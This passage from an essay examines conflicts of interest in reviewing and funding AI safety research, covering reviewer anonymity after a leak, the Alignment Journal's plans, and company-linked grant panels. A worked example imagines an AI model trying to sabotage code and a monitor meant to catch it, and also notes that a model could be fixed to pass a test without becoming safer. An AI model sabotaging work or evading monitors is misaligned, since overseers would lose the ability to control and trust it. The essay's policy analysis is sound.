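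The leak affected other venues less. OpenReview's server logs showed only a minor effect on ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for language-technology conferences, according to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). Nearly all of the service's reviews were already final. It replaced the exposed chairs of nine papers as a precaution, and promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers if the previous reviewers' names had leaked. ACL, the association behind the service, threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used the leaked information.

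The leak shows that some people will pressure reviewers whose names they learn while scores can still change. It is weaker evidence against naming reviewers after the decision, when a bribe would be pointless. But reviewers could still face reprisals, especially in a small field, where someone whose paper was rejected may later review the reviewer's grant application.

### How well a small field can hide its reviewers

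Authors in a small field may be able to identify their reviewers without a leak. In the invented field of 30 specialists, only about seven people were free to review a proposal. The authors could work out who those seven were, then narrow the list using the wording and opinions in the reviews.

Software may make it easier to identify anonymous reviewers. *ECHO* (2026) investigates whether someone could use public material to link an anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission, and checks the answers against signed reviews from 11 journals. The Alignment Journal acknowledges that it can't stop authors from privately asking a language model to guess who reviewed their work. It sees a further risk in publishing the discussion, because anyone could then try. If this becomes a problem, the journal may help reviewers disguise their writing.

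### Secret, open and semi-confidential review

"Open review" can mean publishing the reviews, the reviewers' names or both. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read the reviews | Who learns the reviewers' names |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (ICML until 2025) | Authors, reviewers and chairs | Organisers only |
| Partly open (NeurIPS) | Everyone, if the paper is accepted or its authors agree | Organisers only |
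| Fully open (ICLR) | Everyone, for all papers | Organisers only |
| Semi-confidential (Alignment Journal's tentative plan) | Authors, reviewers and editors; everyone can read a reviewer abstract of an accepted paper | Everyone by default, if the paper is accepted |
| Signed (F1000's journals) | Everyone | Everyone |

Publishing anonymous reviews is popular. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people and found that 89% favoured releasing at least the reviews of accepted papers. About 57% thought openness made decisions fairer, and 48% said they felt more incentive to write a good review if it might become public. But a third feared being identified from their published reviews, and that share may have risen since, because the survey predates the leak. The respondents were also involved in ICLR 2025, so they had already chosen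 to take part in a fully open conference.

Rao and colleagues also used AI to compare reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. ICLR's were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete. These differences are small, and the two conferences differ in other ways besides openness.

Publishing a review lets readers judge its arguments, but they can't tell whether an anonymous critic is the author's competitor. Signed reviews would reveal that, but they would also expose junior researchers to reprisals from people who may later decide on their jobs or grants. Some would presumably soften their criticism or refuse to review.

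The Alignment Journal's tentative plan is meant to combine some of the benefits of anonymous and named review. Its organisers think that confidentiality encourages honest discussion and protects junior reviewers, but also lets people write poor reviews without consequences. Reviewers would be anonymous while the Journal considered a paper, which would protect them from the kind of pressure seen at ICLR as long as their identities stayed secret. By default, the Journal would name them only if it accepted the paper.

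A reviewer who has written a harsh report will stay anonymous if the Journal rejects the paper, but the authors will probably learn the reviewer's name if the Journal accepts it. A nervous reviewer might therefore write a milder report or push harder for rejection. The Journal could reduce this problem by letting critical reviewers opt out of being named.

The Journal admits that its reviewers, like those at traditional journals, could "torpedo good papers unjustly without being revealed". Outsiders might notice, because the Journal announces the papers it sends for review. If one never appears in the Journal, readers can infer that it was rejected or withdrawn, and they can judge the preprint for themselves. They still wouldn't see the reviewers' reasons. The Journal could borrow NeurIPS's rule and let authors publish the anonymous reviews of their rejected papers. Readers could then see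 a bad argument without learning who made it, and the editors, who know the reviewer's name, could check whether the reviewer had a private stake.

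## Whether AI company employees and shareholders should review safety research

Some of the people who run the Alignment Journal work for companies whose AI systems its papers may discuss. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, is a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Tsimerman, an adviser, works on OpenAI's safety team. When the organisers set out their tentative plans in *An alignment journal*, they hoped to bring company researchers together with academics and independent organisations, but they had not yet settled a policy on conflicts of interest.

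### What company researchers know and what they stand to lose

Company researchers can often study models before outsiders see them. OpenAI pointed out in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that some safety research needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. A reviewer with that access might know that a proposed lie detector works on small models but fails on large ones. Li's study of NIH suggests that the benefit of such knowledge can outweigh the harm from some bias, although NIH had already excluded applicants' colleagues from reviewing.

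A ban would also make reviewers harder to find in a small field. If ten of the 30 specialists in the invented field worked for AI companies, excluding them would reduce the number of people free to review a proposal from seven to about five.

However, employees may own shares in their company, compete with the applicant's employer, or have to judge work that could embarrass their colleagues. Of these conflicts, the shares may matter least when one employee judges one proposal. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of shares, and a proposed study has a 20% chance of exposing a flaw that would lower the company's value by 0.1%. Approving the study would cost the reviewer 0.2 × 0.001 × $2 million = $400 on average. An angry manager could easily cost them more, so selling the shares wouldn't make an employee impartial.

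A reviewer's stake also depends on the paper's subject. A Google DeepMind researcher has little to lose from a theorem about learning. The Alignment Journal normally declines papers that test AI models without making a theoretical advance, which should help it avoid many of the worst conflicts. But it also invites counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and AI companies will sometimes have made those claims.

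### Ties at the Alignment Journal

Van Roy's job at Google DeepMind matters more to the Journal's decisions than Tsimerman's at OpenAI, because Tsimerman is an adviser and advisers don't normally handle papers. The senior editors make decisions by consensus until the Journal adopts a formal system of governance, so one of the eight could presumably delay a paper, though the other seven could ask for reasons.

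Another adviser, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, has appointed him to its board and its safety committee. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. Recusing himself from evaluations of other companies' models is sensible because a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI. If he followed the same rule at the Journal, he would not act as ombudsman in a dispute over a test of any company's model.

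The Journal's organisers have been wary of company money. When a commenter asked about support from AI companies, managing editor Jess Riedel replied that the risk of real or apparent bias was probably too great. He thought the Journal would at least need to disclose the funding on every paper by the company's employees and make sure that the editor and reviewers were unbiased. The organisers were more open to personal donations from current or former employees. The Journal receives in-kind support from NTT Research, a corporate laboratory where Riedel's profile lists him as a senior research scientist.

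### Who pays for grants and who chooses them

A company can pay for a grant programme without choosing the grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's £27 million. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection process and would fund additional projects that had already passed review.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* let every funder, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, score full applications. When the institute announced the grants, it did not mention whether any company had done so. An unsuccessful applicant who had proposed to test Anthropic's models would want to know whether Anthropic had scored their application.

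Some of the project's expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus, also have ties to AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute describes Zico Kolter as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, he is also a director of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs its safety committee. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, though the institute's list marks her entry as to be confirmed.

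The published rules don't give these advisers a vote on applications. But advice on a programme's priorities can matter more than a vote, because researchers may never propose work on a topic the funder leaves out. Advisers from outside the companies can also have a stake in which projects get funded. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is an adviser, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the first grants.

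The AI Safety Fund shows how the separation between those who fund research and those who choose the grantees can disappear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from its founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Tallinn. The Meridian Institute administered the fund independently when the first grants were made, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

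The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025 named 11 winners, who shared more than $5 million. The Forum had received over 100 proposals and described the review as rigorous, but did not name the reviewers. Outsiders can't tell whether company employees took part, or how much of the selection Meridian had finished before it left. Apollo Research won a grant for monitors that look for signs of scheming by AI agents, so the funders may have an interest in the results.

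| Programme | Source of the money | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, philanthropists and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS | UK AISI's reviewers and board; funders could also score in the first round |
| AI Safety Fund, at first | Four AI companies and several philanthropists | Meridian Institute, as independent administrator |
| AI Safety Fund, since 2025 | The same | Frontier Model Forum, with unnamed reviewers |
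| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna, with more expected from AI company shareholders | Its own staff |

### Donors whose money comes from company shares

Coefficient Giving has had ties to AI companies for years. In 2017, as Open Philanthropy, it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its then executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky has since left both organisations and joined Anthropic. The non-profit vehicle described earlier now holds Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

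More of Coefficient Giving's money may soon come from AI company shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) calls the funder a favourite of Anthropic executives. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new philanthropy when Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

The donations could be very large. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If each owns about 1.8% of the company, as Forbes estimated, the pledges cover about 10% of Anthropic (7 × 1.8% × 80%). Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014.

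The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. On these figures, every $100 billion rise in Anthropic's value would add about $10 billion to the pledges, and an equal fall would remove as much. If a safety failure caused the fall, donors would have less to spend on investigating failures when the need was most obvious, though this dependence doesn't bias any particular grant decision.

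Donors can also influence grantmakers without asking for anything. A grantmaker who hopes for money from Anthropic's founders may hesitate to fund an organisation that campaigns against Anthropic. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic employees' separate donations might favour the same kinds of work because the employees share colleagues, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest in the company.

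The post also acknowledges the objection that Anthropic has thousands of employees with diverse views, and some may fund the company's critics, just as some drug company employees donate to groups that criticise the industry. One person who had sold some OpenAI shares donated about $360,000 of their own money in a year, and came to prefer backing researchers they found unusually exciting over projects they thought the whole community should support. Such individual preferences are some evidence against a single bloc of donors, but they also mean that researchers who know a shareholder personally may have an advantage.

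### Evidence on industry influence

Research on industry influence has focused on authors and funders more than reviewers. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies, and that standard checks for bias in the methods did not explain the difference. Reviewers who rely on the same checks might therefore miss industry bias in a paper. But we can't infer from the review how a company's employee would rate somebody else's work.

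In computer science, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared how large technology companies fund academics with the tobacco industry's methods. It argued that funding can affect which questions researchers ask and help companies find sympathetic academics. The paper is better evidence of how companies could exert influence than of how often their money changes a researcher's conclusions.

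In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose relevant industry ties, which they say are now especially common with AI companies. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay responding to the letter, supports disclosure of funding, because readers can't see every choice an author makes about which questions to raise and which objections to take seriously. It also describes how a company can mislead people by funding only accurate research.

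Suppose 20 honest teams test an AI system with a serious flaw, and each has a 25% chance of missing it. On average, 15 teams find the flaw and five don't. If a company then funds only those five, and each publishes three more reassuring papers, the literature will contain 20 reassuring papers and 15 critical ones. A company employee on a grant panel could have a similar effect by supporting teams that ask questions that suit the company, even if every team reports its results accurately.

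However, the essay doubts that industry money has skewed philosophy. It argues that most philosophical work on AI is critical, partly because journals and grant programmes reward people for finding ethical problems. It gives no count of papers, so this claim is an informed opinion. But a similar incentive exists in AI safety, where an organisation that warns about dangerous models may raise money more easily when its tests find danger. Replacing every reviewer from an AI company with one from such an organisation would change the direction of the likely bias without removing it.

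### A proposal to test a company's safety claims

Suppose an AI company claims its monitoring software catches at least 99% of its model's attempts to sabotage code. A university team asks a funder for money to test the claim with 100 staged attempts. One of the company's engineers knows that the version available to outsiders runs without the monitor, so the team would be testing the wrong system.

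Other experts could find some of the plan's weaknesses without the engineer. Suppose the team will reject the company's claim if the monitor misses four or more attempts. A statistician could calculate that the test has about a 74% chance of exposing the shortfall if the monitor catches only 95% of attempts. The statistician might recommend using 300 attempts, but wouldn't know about the missing monitor.

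If the engineer is a voting reviewer, the panel learns about the problem but the company gains a vote. Suppose four independent reviewers rate the proposal 8, 8, 7 and 7, and the funder requires a mean of 7. A 3 from the engineer lowers the mean from 7.5 to 6.6, and the proposal fails.

As a non-voting adviser, the engineer can still argue against the proposal. If the engineer persuades three of the four reviewers to lower their ratings by a point each, the mean falls to 6.75 and the proposal fails anyway. The reviewers may have good reason to listen, but they would struggle to separate the fact that the monitor is missing from the engineer's opinion that the whole project is a waste of money.

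A respondent only answers the panel's written factual questions, as suggested earlier for recused specialists. Here the panel might ask whether the public version runs the monitor. The applicants would see the answer and could request access to the right system or change their plan.

| Engineer's role | Does the panel learn about the missing monitor? | How could the company hurt the proposal? | How much of the plan does the company see? |
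|---|---|---|---|
| Voting reviewer | Probably | By voting and arguing against it | All of it |
| Non-voting adviser | Probably | By arguing against it | All of it |
| Respondent | If it asks the right question | By giving false or selective facts | Only what the questions reveal |
| No role | Perhaps only after the work starts | It has no direct way to | None of it |

The respondent's role seems best for most such proposals. The panel should score the proposal before asking its questions, so that the company's answers don't influence its view of everything else. It should then change the scores only for reasons it records. It should also ask for documents where possible, because nobody outside the company can easily check what the engineer says.

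The engineer should have no role if the test depends on surprising the company. Even a short question to the engineer could reveal to the company which behaviour to fix before the test, and the model might then pass without being any safer in general. The funder could instead award a small first grant for checking access to the system, and release the rest once the team shows it can test the right system.

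### Rules for company reviewers

Conference rules on shared affiliations would already keep the engineer from reviewing colleagues' paper about the test, but not the university team's. A safety funder would need a rule that covers the company under study as well as the applicants' employers. Journalism has a precedent. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter with a significant conflict, such as a spouse who works for an AI company, from covering that company directly. For tests of a company's safety claims, Christiano's wider recusal would be safer because it also excludes the company's competitors.

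Public funders already limit the shares a reviewer can hold. NIH sets the limit at $10,000, while UKRI allows no shares in a company named in the application. UKRI's rule suits AI safety better because shares in a private company are hard to value. A funder could count all direct holdings and options but exempt diversified funds, since many people's pensions include some Microsoft or Alphabet stock.

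A funder could go further and require reviewers to sell their shares, though the Alignment Project's guidance doesn't mention this. Employees of private companies often can't sell whenever they like, so the rule would exclude many of them until their company went public. It would make most sense for a funder's permanent staff, who make hundreds of decisions. For someone who reviews two proposals a year, it's simpler to sit out the ones where they have a conflict.

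Cooling-off periods are also used, usually lasting three years after someone leaves an employer. They matter at UK AISI, whose staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But people can keep their shares long after they leave, so the three years should start only once they have left and sold their shares. People can also form new ties after the period ends. A three-year period after Christiano's first job at OpenAI would have ended in 2024, before he joined the Foundation's board.

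A funder could allow at most one AI company employee among three reviewers, and none from the company under study. This would keep some company knowledge on the panel without giving companies control. The rule described earlier, which allows at most one reviewer from each institution, isn't enough to prevent that control, because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could fill all three places. These companies compete with one another, but all three might prefer that a study recommending stricter regulation never happened.

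Funders should also publish what each company did in a programme, including whether it helped choose the topics, scored applications or could veto a grant. OpenAI's statement about the Alignment Project is a partial example. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same for the AI Safety Fund without naming reviewers, by stating how many worked for its member companies and whether they voted.
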